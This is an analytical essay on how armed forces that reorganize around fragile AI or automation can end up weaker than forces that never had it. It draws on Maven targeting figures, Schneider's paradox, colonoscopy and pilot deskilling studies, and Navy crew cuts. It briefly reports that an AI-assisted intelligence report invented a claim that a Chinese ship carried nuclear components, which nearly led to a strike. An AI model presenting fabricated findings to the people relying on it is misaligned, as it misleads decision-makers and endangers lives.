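# Military dependence on fragile AI: when a force ends up weaker than if it had never had the system

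## How a force can end up weaker with a system than without it

An armed force depends on an AI system when it can no longer do some task acceptably without it. The task might be reading surveillance footage, scheduling supplies or choosing targets. Such dependence is ordinary, since armies have depended on radios and diesel for generations. It becomes a worry when the system is fragile, meaning that it works in ordinary conditions but fails badly when conditions change or an enemy attacks it. The argument is that a force that has reorganized around a fragile system can fight worse after losing it than a force that never had it, and that governments should weigh this before they give new systems to fighting units.

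The United States already uses AI for this kind of work on a large scale. In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command ran Anthropic's language model Claude inside Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, put the result at roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 strikes over 38 days. That pace makes such systems attractive, but it is also why a headquarters might stop keeping the people who used to do the job.

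### One task, three outcomes

In a hypothetical headquarters, 100 people find, check and rank targets by hand, and together they clear 100 targets a day. An AI system then lets 20 people clear several hundred a day. The headquarters keeps 20 people and sends the other 80 elsewhere.

While the system works, this headquarters is far stronger than it was. If the system fails after the staff cut, the remaining 20 people have to do the whole job by hand. At the old pace they would clear 20 targets a day, and they will probably be slower than that. A neighbouring headquarters that never got the system still has its 100 people and still clears 100 targets a day. On the day of the failure, the neighbour is the stronger of the two, clearing at least five times as many targets.

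The gap opens when a force changes its staffing, training, equipment or doctrine on the assumption that the system will work, and the system then fails. If the first headquarters had kept all its people and kept them in practice, losing the system would have put it back roughly where it started, minus the price of the software. Some of this reorganization happens without anyone ordering it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI in targeting reshapes the way people organize and carry out the work. Habits therefore change before any staffing table does.

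Early fielding means giving a system to operational units before testing has established how it fails, including under attack. It is separate from reorganizing around the system, which a force may do years later or never. The danger is that the force starts to reorganize before anyone knows what a failure would look like. Whether early fielding is worth that risk depends on how likely the failure is and how much the system adds in the meantime.

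### Where the loss comes from

Deskilling is one way a force can end up weaker with a system than without it. People lose a skill, or never acquire it, because a machine does the task. In the invented headquarters, the veterans get rusty and the new arrivals never learn the manual method. A refresher course may help the veterans, but the newcomers would have to learn the method from scratch. Scientific American describes a medical study that hints at how fast deskilling can happen. Specialists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before an AI tool arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

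A force can also lose redundancy, the spare people or equipment that can take over when something fails. The 80 departed staff provided redundancy, though they wouldn't have seemed spare while they were doing the work. Replacing equipment can have the same effect. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data. Much of the overlap between those systems may have been wasteful, but they were unlikely to all fail at once. How much redundancy the military lost depends on whether anyone could still turn on and operate the old systems.

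The remaining way a force can end up weaker is by making plans that depend on the system working. Assumed performance is how well plans and doctrine expect a system to work, whether or not tests have shown that it does. Suppose the division's commander, counting on the system for several hundred targets a day, spreads the battalions thinner and attacks on a wider front. When the system fails, the battalions are already in the wrong places. The neighbouring division, which never expected more than 100 targets a day, planned a smaller attack and can still carry it out. This damage occurs even if the headquarters keeps all its old staff, so retaining them is only a partial safeguard.

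Maven shows how far assumed performance can differ from measured performance. In 2024 evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Kane and Chaudhry write, the system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Those are the latest public figures, so nobody outside the program can say whether the gap has since changed. Intelligence officials have nonetheless publicly committed to a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour. That goal is not yet doctrine, but a planner who relies on it is assuming a level of performance that no published test supports.

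### Why a force does this to itself

The force's own managers cut the 80 posts in peacetime, before the enemy had done anything, for reasons that made sense at the time. Forces often buy such systems in large part to save staff.

A force that ends up weaker with a system has given up its fallback, meaning the people, equipment and procedures it would use to do the same task if the system failed. A fallback costs money every year and brings no return until something breaks. In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider concedes that her own advice has this drawback. She writes that old equipment and paper procedures are expensive to keep, and that drilling the less effective manual method takes time away from practicing the better digital one. A commander who skips the manual drills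 will therefore look more capable in every exercise in which the network stays up.

An enemy who studies the force can look for the one system whose loss would hurt it most. Systems can also fail without an attack. Schneider cites two such failures from a single day in July 2015, when a faulty router grounded 1,200 United Airlines flights and a software configuration problem stopped trading on the New York Stock Exchange for four hours. An enemy, however, can wait to attack until the force needs the system most.

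### Ways of failing

Whether a fallback helps depends on how the system fails. In an outage, the staff can see that the system is down and switch to the fallback, if they have one. If the output is degraded, the system still runs, but it may be slower, make more errors or fail to detect some kinds of target, and somebody has to judge when it has become bad enough to abandon. The hardest case is wrong output that nobody notices, because people keep using the system even when they have a working fallback.

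A participant in a training exercise described a small example in War on the Rocks (2026). An AI system was watching a hotel's surveillance feeds for the team playing the enemy. When a trainee on the other side slipped out by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise, the system was working normally but ranked that feed below others where it had more confident matches. A later sensor cue prompted an analyst to rewind the footage by hand, and the analyst recognized the trainee by a slightly uneven walk. The participant offers this as an illustration, not as proof. Still, the recovery required a cue from a separate sensor and an analyst who could do the job without the AI system.

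Often no such cue comes, or people ignore it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) recounts work at Wharton, the business school, which found that users of language models follow the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. Speed makes this worse. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at about 10%, and reviewers spent around 20 seconds on each decision. (The Israeli military disputes parts of that reporting.)

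A system's wrong output can also make people perform worse than they would without it, even if they haven't lost skills and no staff have been cut. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, published in AI Frontiers, reports an experiment in which nurses rated how worried they were about intensive-care patients, sometimes with an AI prediction and sometimes without. The nurses did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than they did unaided, and much worse than unaided with misleading ones. Their training was the same in each case, so the bad advice itself caused the harm.

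In September 2026, CNN reported a military near miss of this type, in a story quoted by Johnstone (2026) in *The Real Danger Of AI*. According to CNN, an AI-assisted intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, but the AI had made this up. US aircraft were apparently in the air to attack the ship before human intelligence caught the mistake, and CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war".

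### Schneider's capability-vulnerability paradox

The best-developed version of this worry predates current AI systems and concerns digital technology in general. Schneider sorts states by how much their conventional fighting relies on it. Digitally independent states use almost no digital technology. Digitally enabled states use it to enhance their operations but can fight without it. For example, a radar crew takes targeting data over a network but goes back to the radar's own targeting when the network drops. Digitally dependent states have built their campaigns around the network and kept no way to fight without it. A shorter version of her argument, The National Interest's *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox*, separates enabled from dependent states by whether they have kept analog or hard-copy processes to use when the digital ones degrade. By that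 test, two forces with identical equipment can fall into different categories. In 2016 she thought that few states, if any, were fully dependent, but that the United States was heading that way.

The paradox is that the same step makes a force more capable and more vulnerable. Her example is the radar that guides a surface-to-air missile. The older analog radar takes long training, its display is hard to read, and headquarters can pass it only a few targets. The digital upgrade is easy to read, receives targets from other sources and counters jamming automatically. For the SA-3 missile, it raises the advertised chance of a kill from 0.5 to between 0.72 and 0.99. But the upgrade also adds networks, software and outsourced hardware that an enemy can attack. And since crews no longer need to understand how the radar works, they may lose the ability to spot a deception and override the system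 by hand. She mentions the Israeli raid of 2007, when Syria's fairly competent air defences did not react to aircraft entering its airspace. Later reports suggested a cyber attack, though nobody has confirmed one.

Schneider's CNAS paper gives figures for the analog radar and for the digital radar when it is working, but none for the digital radar under attack with a crew that has never used anything else. That missing figure is necessary to show that a force can end up weaker with a system than without it. Schneider ranks digitally independent states as the least likely to win a war. She argues that dependence makes a strong force vulnerable and crises more dangerous. The further claim that the force then becomes weaker than one that never modernized depends on lost skills, missing redundancy and overconfident plans.

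One of her examples comes close to that step. Reconnaissance aircraft once brought their photographs and recordings home for specialist agencies to interpret. The US Air Force now sends the data in near real time to the processing centres of the Distributed Common Ground System. If an enemy cut the link, aircraft would have to land and upload huge volumes of data through portals not designed for raw intelligence. This might be slower than the old routine, depending on how much of that routine survives.

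Schneider concludes that digital dependence gives both sides a reason to strike first. A weaker state facing a digitally dependent one knows that it will lose unless it cripples the networks at the outset. The stronger state knows this too, and it cannot fight well without its networks, so it has reason to destroy the weaker state's means of attack before they are used, even though it would win a straightforward fight. Two governments that would both prefer peace could go to war this way. Schneider compares this to Japan's dependence on oil before Pearl Harbor. A US embargo threatened to immobilize its navy, and that threat weighed heavily in the decision to attack.

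This part of the case rests on the assumption that attackers in cyberspace have the advantage over defenders. Schneider called that the consensus in 2016 but allowed that it could change. In 2019 she restated the paradox for military revolutions in general. In that version, instability depends on how much a force relies on the new technology and how well its adversaries can exploit that reliance. She judged that greater centralization and reliance on data could make the digital revolution destabilizing. A digitally enabled force with a working fallback avoids most of the pressure, because an attacker gains much less by striking it first.

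### The argument applied to AI

Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the concern to AI in an essay for Foreign Affairs on 20 August 2026. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) is about how the military's growing use of AI affects decision-making and human judgement as the Pentagon works ever more capable systems into operations and training. Schneider worried chiefly about networks that an enemy could break, with the unpractised radar crew as a secondary problem, whereas Probasco is concerned with the people. Training matters especially because it produces the officers who would have to manage without the system.

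Kane and Chaudhry, writing the same week, expect failure to look like an operator trained to move fast approving a strike on a building that the model confidently misidentified. They still want the Pentagon to adopt AI widely, but argue that operators will bypass systems whose failures nobody has mapped. If they are right about that, distrust would keep some units from ever becoming dependent, a safeguard that the invented headquarters lacks.

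### What has to be true

The headquarters example is invented, so it cannot show whether real forces end up weaker this way. That depends on five conditions. Staff must lose enough manual skill during the system's service life to matter. Forces must actually cut staff, rather than promise savings and keep everyone. Planners must treat the system's assumed performance as fact. The failure must last longer than it takes to improvise a fallback, so a six-month outage in wartime matters far more than a six-hour one, which is mostly a nuisance. Finally, the force that never had the system must survive long enough for the comparison to mean anything. If an enemy with working AI would have beaten it in the first week, its 100 practised targeteers would have made little difference. This last condition seems the easiest to dispute, and no study of doctors or pilots can support it.

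There is no publicly known case of a force that reorganized around AI and then had an enemy defeat that AI in battle. Kane and Chaudhry describe none in the Iran campaign. This is weak reassurance, because militaries have strong reasons to keep such a defeat secret and would not notice some of these defeats themselves. Nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in that campaign were correct, so nobody can say how many of the errors Iran caused.

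## Skill loss when AI or automation is taken away: doctors, pilots and programmers

When a headquarters loses its AI system, how well it copes depends partly on what its people forgot, or never learned, while the system did the work. No public study appears to have tested this in a real headquarters, but researchers have studied doctors, airline pilots, programmers and paid online participants working without a machine they had got used to. The results are mixed, and the best known, the drop in detection at Polish colonoscopy centres, is one of the hardest to interpret.

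### The Polish colonoscopy study

Colonoscopy is a fair comparison for some military surveillance work because both involve searching live video. The doctor draws a camera back through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Detection software analyses the same video and marks suspicious spots on the screen.

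*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that installed AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were in a trial in which the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Working without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before installation (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely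 changed the result. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination stayed about the same, though there were few of them to count.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software's marks and searched with less focus without them. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was running. If so, the doctors may still have the skill but be out of the habit of using it, which would presumably be quicker to fix than a loss of skill.

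### What else changed in those three months

The Polish study's before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. The national screening programme stopped on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers could adjust for age and sex but not for factors missing from the records, such as how long each doctor spent looking.

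In the supplementary analysis, doctors using the software in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any software. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either something besides AI was lowering detection rates in early 2022, or the doctors' skills had declined so much that even the software couldn't make up for it.

Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the view that the doctors' skills declined. They suggest that randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups used it on other days and had already become worse at working without it. A military could make the same mistake if it compared a new system with the unaided performance of operators who normally use it every day. It would be safer to compare it with how those operators performed before the system was introduced.

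Chance may also have inflated the fall in detection. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, about 12 points, and a centre tends to do less well after an unusually good quarter. Settling the question would have required data from similar centres that had no AI during the same months. If detection had also fallen by six points there, AI could not have been the reason.

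The journal printed several letters in reply. In one with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected more to the word "deskilling" than to the numbers. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and put their attention elsewhere, which is harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it would need without the tool. This describes the military problem fairly well, because forces often buy such a system to free people for other work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials should come next.

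### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) found no deskilling in a trial of 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics, who performed 5,013 colonoscopies. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both the Polish and the Norwegian papers.) Each doctor worked for a period without the software, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, that share went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%, so the software neither helped them nor had a lasting effect. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between the patients, their final rate was indistinguishable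 from their initial one.

This study is closer to the military case than the Polish one is, because the doctors actually lost the software. Its results still don't rule out a real loss of skill. The statistical uncertainty for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, which is nearly the Polish result. They also had little reason to rely on the software, because it wasn't helping them. The less experienced doctors were about a year and a half further into the study by the last phase, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

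Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). Their hospital installed the software in half its examination rooms, and over three years and 4,712 matched colonoscopies, adenoma detection did not fall in the rooms without it. Again, doctors could have improved for other reasons over that time. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the software's developers were on the research team. The editorial also wrongly describes the drop in the Polish study as concentrated among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were experienced.

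Reviews haven't settled whether using AI erodes doctors' skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, from October 2026, counts the Polish study as the only direct evidence of clinical deskilling. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, from September 2026, cites an observational study that found a decline and a prospective trial that didn't, and calls the research inconsistent. That seems right. Experienced doctors may get worse at searching unaided within months of getting AI, but nobody has shown this convincingly, and the best evidence on what happens after the AI is removed suggests little lasting harm.

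### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Cockpits were automated decades before endoscopy rooms, so researchers can study pilots who have spent most of their careers with automation. Psychologists worried about pilots' memory even before cockpits were automated. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of where the aircraft was and recognizing when something was abnormal.

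In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested whether automation erodes the skills of pilots who keep flying. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator and removed the automation piece by piece.

The pilots could still fly well by hand. On the arrival, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds using only basic instruments and 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could easily be chance. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying on basic instruments alone. Oddly, they did worst with only part of the automation on. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 speeds while a computer managed the throttle and showed them where to steer, and 2 of 32 when they did everything themselves.

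The pilots had more trouble with navigation. Without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route, only one pilot got through the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to give up the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude on the chart. They could still operate the old radio navigation equipment, but they had stopped checking where they were and working out what came next.

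Casner and colleagues also secretly switched off the fault warnings and then introduced instrument faults. The pilots nearly always said something was wrong, but they often didn't act on it. Twelve of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, although the cockpit had another altimeter that worked. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 triggered the stall warning, eight of them at least four times. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse a few familiar faults and these weren't among them.

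The pilots whose minds wandered most during the session made the most navigation errors. Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose them otherwise. It could also just mean that inattentive people make mistakes. A larger weakness is that the study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and no earlier scores to show how good these 16 used to be. Forgetting is still the most likely explanation, because all of them said they had trained thoroughly in the old navigation methods.

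### Bainbridge's ironies

Three decades earlier, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had explained why this might happen. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) was mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial sites, where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by to take over.

The operator takes over when the computer can't cope, and these situations call for more skill than ordinary running does. But the computer has been doing the ordinary running, which is where operators used to get their practice, so the operator has less skill than a manual operator would have had. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation, and clumsy early corrections add to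 the workload.

Bainbridge writes that even motivated people can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour, which makes them poorly suited to standing by while a machine works. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A targeting system that keeps producing plausible lists as its accuracy declines makes its failure hard to notice.

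Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely intervene. By that reasoning, a system that crashes every week does less damage to its users' skills than one that runs perfectly for three years and then stops. Operators at one plant Bainbridge knew of seem to have understood this. Managers had to stay through the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

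Bainbridge based her argument on other people's research and ran no experiment of her own. The pilots' results fit her argument well. The pilots were weakest at working out what had gone wrong, a skill the computer normally gives them no reason to practise. She also raised a concern that a study of veterans can't address. Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of 1983, and the plants depended on skills that the next generation would never have.

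### Skills that people never learn

Losing a skill and never learning it both count as deskilling, but they require different evidence. Researchers can detect a lost skill by comparing people's performance with their own earlier performance. A recruit who joins after the system is introduced has no earlier record of working without it, so the only useful comparison is with someone who learned the job without the system.

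Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the other group had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. Debugging is also the skill people would most need when checking AI-written code.

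Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. The groups that had it write or repair their code averaged 24% to 39%. The groups that asked it for explanations averaged 65% or more, including a few people who had also let it write the code. Each group had only two to seven people, and they chose their own approach, so the pattern is only suggestive.

More than half of the participants had been coding for seven years or longer, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior. The AI users scored lower at every level of experience, so experienced programmers can also fail to learn something new when they use AI. The study's main limit is its scale. Participants worked for about an hour with one small library and took a quiz straight afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with tools that act on their own, because users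 don't have to think up questions.

In the pilot studies, about a third of the people on the first recruitment platform who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. A military exercise "without AI" may therefore test less than it appears to unless somebody checks that participants aren't using it.

Failure to learn is also harder to see in ordinary work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that, for AI use generally, large-scale usage data capture people applying skills they already have, while controlled studies can measure learning but only in small groups. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. In a military, good exercise results could come mostly from people who trained before the system arrived, and would then be weak evidence of how well their replacements will perform.

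### Compared with someone who never had the tool

The claim that a force can end up weaker with a system than without it compares two forces, whereas the colonoscopy studies mostly compare doctors with their own past performance. A good unit can get noticeably worse and still be better than a mediocre one that never adopted the system. Before AI arrived, detection rates at the four Polish centres ranged from 21.7% to 39.7%, a spread three times as large as the average fall. The best centre's rate fell by about 12 points and still ended above the starting rates of two of the others.

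A trainee who learns with an automated system may have scores that hold steady or even improve each year, but still improve more slowly than a trainee who learns by hand. The first trainee's record would show no deskilling, yet when the system fails, that trainee does worse work than the second.

Testing whether people end up worse off after losing a tool than if they had never had it requires an experiment that gives the tool to some people at random, takes it away and compares the two groups. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with a total of 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, some participants worked through 12 fraction problems with a chatbot that already had the answers, while others worked without one. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone got the same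 three problems to do alone. People who had just lost the chatbot solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for people who had never had it.

That gap was too big, the researchers explain, because they had dropped anyone who couldn't solve at least three of the first 12 problems, and the chatbot helped some weak participants pass. In the second experiment, they screened everyone before giving anyone the chatbot. The gap shrank, with the chatbot group scoring 71% and the other group 77%, but it was still unlikely to be due to chance. People who had mostly asked the chatbot for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people who had never had it. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the chatbot group scored 76% and the other group 89%.

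People who lose an AI tool can do worse than people who never had one, at least for a few minutes. It is doubtful whether the same thing would happen in a headquarters. The participants had the chatbot for no more than about 15 minutes, which is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. Liu and colleagues think that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that the chatbot's users had also missed practice. In two of the three experiments, these users were significantly more likely to skip problems, but their pay didn't depend on correct answers. An intelligence officer with troops waiting has better reasons to keep trying. On the other hand, the officer would have relied on the tool for months or years.

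### From individuals to a headquarters

Taken at face value, the Polish result is a fall of about a fifth in the doctors' detection rate. If the staff of the invented headquarters lost a fifth of their speed in the same way, all 100 people working by hand would clear about 80 targets a day. The headquarters would then be weaker than its neighbour, which clears 100. With only 20 people left, it would clear 16 a day, compared with 20 if they had kept their skills. Most of the collapse in that example therefore comes from the missing 80 people, and the loss of skill makes it somewhat worse.

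If the remaining 20 never learned the manual method, however, they might clear almost nothing at first, and adding more people like them wouldn't help much. Skill loss could do the most damage in this case, and the nearest evidence comes from learners in other fields. Besides Shen and Tamkin's programmers, Liu and colleagues cite high school students who did worse at unaided maths after practising with GPT-4, and undergraduates who did worse after coursework with AI help.

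No equivalent test of soldiers or intelligence analysts appears to be public. The pilot results are probably the best guide to what one would find. An analyst who checks targets by hand has to remember what has already been verified, compare sources that disagree and notice when one is wrong. These tasks are much more like navigating and diagnosing faults, the skills that had declined in the simulator, than like steering. Military staff also change jobs often, so a headquarters could run out of people who remember the old method sooner than an airline or a hospital would.

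### How fast skills return

None of these researchers tracked people day by day after they lost the AI or automation. Liu and colleagues tested participants within minutes of removing the AI and don't know whether the effect would have lasted until that evening. Pedersen and colleagues came closest, and suggest that the effect seen in Poland may fade once doctors stop using AI altogether. But they averaged examinations over a long final phase, which could hide poor performance in the first two weeks. Those two weeks might be the only ones that matter to a headquarters that loses its system during a battle.

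Aviation regulators limit how long a pilot's skills can go unused. Under the rules that Casner and colleagues describe, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but loses the right to fly on instruments, which takes more thought, after only six months. The limits don't show how much practice it takes to recover a skill, but they imply that a military staff needs to refresh its ability to plan and cross-check by hand more often than its ability to work the equipment.

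A headquarters that also had to train newcomers from scratch would probably have to take some veterans off the work to teach them, just when it was most short of people who could do that work.

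## Crews and staffs cut in the expectation of automation

The US Navy designed the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for shallow coastal waters, for a core crew of about 40, compared with about 170 on a frigate. Automation on board and support from shore were meant to replace the missing sailors. The Navy committed to the smaller crew by ordering the ships in quantity while it was still testing whether so few people could run one. The ship predates current AI, but government auditors followed it for years and recorded what happened to the crew, the maintenance and the savings.

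### A ship for 40 sailors

The Navy wanted small crews because sailors are expensive. According to GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003), the crew is the largest single cost over a ship's life. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.)

Under the plan described in GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014), the 40 core sailors would operate the ship, and another 15 to 20 would come aboard with one of three sets of equipment, for fighting small boats, hunting mines or hunting submarines. The ship would carry no administrative staff. Contractors would do most of the preventive maintenance in port, and sailors would arrive fully trained, so the planned working day included no time for preventive maintenance or training.

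If the contractors fell behind or a sailor arrived half trained, the extra work would go to a crew of 40 with no spare capacity. Adding people later would also be difficult, because the ship could not house more than 50 core sailors without significant design changes. By July 2014 the Navy had received four of the ships and contracted for 20 more.

### Ten months in Singapore

USS Freedom, the first of the class, left for Singapore in March 2013. Internal Navy reports had warned the year before that 40 sailors might be too few, so the Navy sent 50. They still slept about six hours a day, against a Navy standard of eight, and the engineers slept less. Earlier studies had found similar sleep levels with crews of 40. Navy officials told GAO that sailors at sea don't realistically expect eight hours and may prefer free time to sleep.

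The ten extra sailors had not done the training for this type of ship, which can take about two years, so the experienced sailors had to teach them during the deployment. The original crew needed training too. Across the whole crew, training took about an hour a day that the plan had not allowed for.

Even with 50 sailors, Freedom depended on people outside the core crew. The 19 who came with the equipment for fighting small boats also stood watches and maintained engines. Contractors stayed aboard to help with repairs, and the ship's engineers told GAO that the ship would not have got under way without them. Freedom had also tried out the small crew with the equipment team best able to help it. All 19 jobs in the small-boat team matched jobs in the core crew, compared with only about four of the 20 in the mine-hunting team and one of the 15 in the submarine-hunting team.

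The maintenance plan added to the crew's work. Every 25 days Freedom went back to port for five days, where the contractors had often never worked on it. Sailors said they had to teach these contractors and sometimes repair what the contractors broke. Most of the combat-system compartments were sensitive, so sailors also had to watch while contractors changed batteries and filters. Freedom spent 58% of its time in port in Singapore, while other ships deployed to the region typically spend about 20% in port. It lost 55 mission days to breakdowns.

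Some of these troubles arose because Freedom was the first ship of its class, and the Navy fitted different equipment to later ships. Some of the automation worked well. The ship's air compressors had often broken down before the deployment, but during it sensors showed when they were wearing out, and the Navy replaced them in time. The commander of the Pacific surface fleet concluded, in Marine Link's *Maiden Littoral Combat Ship Deployment* (2014), that the deployment had validated the overall concept. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the fact that the crew was a quarter larger than planned and still short of sleep.

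### More sailors and a bigger bill

The Navy made the crew of 50 permanent. After engine failures on two more of the ships, it reviewed the whole programme in 2016 and merged the core crew with the equipment team. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022) puts the merged crew at about 70. That is 10 to 15 more than under the original plan, which had a core crew of 40 and a total of 55 to 60 people aboard once the equipment team joined.

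The number of people supporting the ships from shore grew much more, from 271 to 862. Evidently, people ashore still had to do some of the work that the Navy had taken off the ships.

In 2014 GAO estimated that each ship would cost $79 million a year over its life, compared with $54 million for a frigate and $88 million for a destroyer with more than four times the crew. The estimate assumed the old crew of 40 and the old shore staff, so the true figure was probably higher. The Pentagon objected that the comparison was unfair because its records for older ships left out some costs. In 2011 the Navy expected to spend $38 billion operating and supporting 35 of the ships. By the end of 2018 its forecast had risen to over $60 billion, after allowing for inflation. Nobody has worked out how much of the increase came from getting the crew size wrong.

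It is also unclear whether the Navy ended up weaker than if it had kept building ships with full crews. Freedom took over exercises and patrols that would otherwise have occupied larger warships. But GAO warned in 2022 that the class would need larger warships to protect it in combat. Two of the class's three sets of equipment were not ready for operations in early 2021, a decade late. Those failures had more to do with weapons and engineering than with crew size.

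The Navy was cutting crews on its older ships as well. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) found that enlisted crews on cruisers and destroyers shrank by about 16% between 2001 and 2009. Part of the cut came from raising the standard working week in the Navy's staffing formula from 67 hours to 70, which made the same work appear to need fewer sailors. The Navy made this change without the analysis its own rules required.

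In 2010 the Navy concluded that the cuts had harmed readiness and began to reverse them. By 2015, according to GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017), higher maintenance costs had offset the savings on personnel. Longer deployments also raised maintenance costs, and GAO did not separate their effect from that of the cuts.

### Discs instead of a school

In 2003 the Navy also closed the six-month course that trained new ship officers. *Navy SWOs a culture in crisis* (Military Times, 2017) reports that the Navy sent them straight to sea with a set of 21 CD-ROMs. The main reason was to save money. *Circles in Surface Warfare Training*, published by the maritime security think tank CIMSEC, adds that the Navy wanted to look innovative at a time when "transformation" was in fashion.

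The Navy told GAO that replacing the school with computer-based training saved about $50 million a year, but it had not measured how well the new officers did their jobs. Officers on 11 ships told GAO that people who had learned from computers needed more teaching once they came aboard. They also said that the crews, which the Navy was cutting at the same time, had fewer people to teach them.

Classroom teaching began to return in late 2010. Admiral Kitchener said of the discs, "That was not a good idea," according to The Washington Times (2021).

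### The 2017 collisions

In 2017 two US destroyers, USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. The McCain's crew thought they had lost steering, but they had accidentally transferred control to another station on the bridge. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, blamed a lack of effective Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures.

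The NTSB found that the ship's touch-screen controls made the crew's mistakes more likely, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. The written instructions did not explain how to transfer control between stations. The US Navy's own inquiry found that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to use the console during a steering failure. The crew had also put the steering in its backup manual mode, which made the accidental transfer of control possible. A fallback can therefore cause an accident if its users haven't practised with it.

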